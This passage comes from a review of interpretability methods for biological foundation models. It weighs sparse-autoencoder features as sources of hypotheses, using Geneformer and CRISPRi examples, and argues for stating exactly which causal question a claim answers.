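A third group treats features as a source of hypotheses. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are most useful for discovering concepts that researchers had not thought of. Simpler methods often do better when the concept is already known, as in detecting whether a text mentions dogs. In one comparison they cite, on 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the language model's original activations.

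In their main example of discovery, researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe each feature. A description such as "mentions a protest" then became a hypothesis. Researchers can test it by labeling which headlines mention a protest and checking whether those headlines get more engagement. This test doesn't use the feature, so it doesn't matter whether the feature missed some protests, responded to other things, or belongs to the language model's true mechanism.

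Peng and colleagues extend this to biology, citing the features Adams and colleagues used to predict how well proteins resist heat. On this view, a plausible story about such a feature only needs to give researchers a reason to run an experiment.

Even a weak match can help a laboratory choose which features to test. In the earlier example with 300 invented features, 20% of all features captured a causal process, compared with 27% of those with a database match. A laboratory that tested only matching features would therefore need an average of about 3.7 experiments to find each causal one, instead of five.

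The headline example makes checking look easier than it usually is in biology. A language model can label thousands of headlines in an afternoon, and the hypothesis is only about a correlation. Testing whether a feature marks the amino acids that make a protein stable requires changing those amino acids, producing the altered proteins and heating them. Kendiukhov's atlases contain more than 100,000 features, so nearly all the stories about them will go untested. An untested story can still be published, and later papers may cite it as a finding.

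Realists, pragmatists and people who want hypotheses give different advice mainly when someone will use a result outside the conditions tested, or when nobody will run the experiment. Suppose a feature suggests that turning down gene A lowers gene B, and CRISPRi confirms this in K562 cells. A company that wants to lower B in the liver needs only a promising hypothesis if it can test liver cells next. Otherwise it needs what the realists ask for, which is to know why turning down A lowered B in K562 cells and whether the same cause operates in the liver.

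### Stating the exact question

Joshi and colleagues think that much of the confusion comes from claims that don't specify what researchers are trying to measure. They ask researchers to state three things: the quantity that would answer their question, the interventions they would use to measure it, and the set of explanations that their evidence can't tell apart. "Does Geneformer have a mitosis circuit?" could then become any of these questions:

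| Question | Intervention | What a positive answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do F1573's top genes belong to recorded mitosis sets? | None | Whether Geneformer uses F1573 |
| How much worse does Geneformer predict AURKB in K562 cells without F1573? | Remove F1573 from the other genes' vectors | Whether other features do the same job |
| Can Geneformer predict AURKB from other features alone? | Remove F1573 and similar features, separately and together | Whether the genes affect one another in cells |
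| How much does AURKB's RNA fall when CDK1 is turned down? | CRISPRi on CDK1 in K562 cells | Whether the effect is direct, and whether it occurs in other cells |

A realist and a pragmatist could agree on the answers to all of these questions. They could also agree that, in the invented XOR network, circuits 1 and 2 are each sufficient but not necessary for the four original inputs. Each of the 85 circuits in the real network is a correct answer to the question "Which parts are enough to reproduce the output?", and they conflict only when someone calls one of them "the circuit".

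This kind of wording is common. Joshi and colleagues had the language model Claude compare 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest more than the method was able to show. The figure falls to 47% without the claims whose only problem was a conventional phrase, such as "the circuit". Other language models agreed only moderately with Claude's ratings, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

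Joshi and colleagues also distinguish the average effect of an intervention from its effect in a single case. They think claims about single cases are largely unverifiable, because such claims concern what would have happened under an intervention that nobody made. This seems too pessimistic for a neural network. Researchers can run the same cell profile through Geneformer with and without feature F1573, although they still have to decide what replaces it. They can't do this with the cell itself, because standard sequencing destroys it.

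Some uses also require more precision than others. According to Joshi and colleagues, detecting a concept requires only that the model's activations separate cases with the concept from cases without it. Editing one piece of a model's knowledge requires isolating the feature that holds it. A researcher trying to correct what Geneformer has learned about cell division would therefore have to answer many questions that one detecting dividing cells can leave open.

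Stating the question precisely can also show which data would settle it. Joshi and colleagues point out that if a text's sentiment and topic always change together, researchers can't tell which one a feature represents. For the same reason, tracing more circuits in undisturbed K562 cells won't show whether Kendiukhov's cascade represents damage or division, but testing irradiated cells could. Even if the result favoured damage, several circuits might carry the damage signal, and a researcher who only wanted to detect damaged cells could use any of them.
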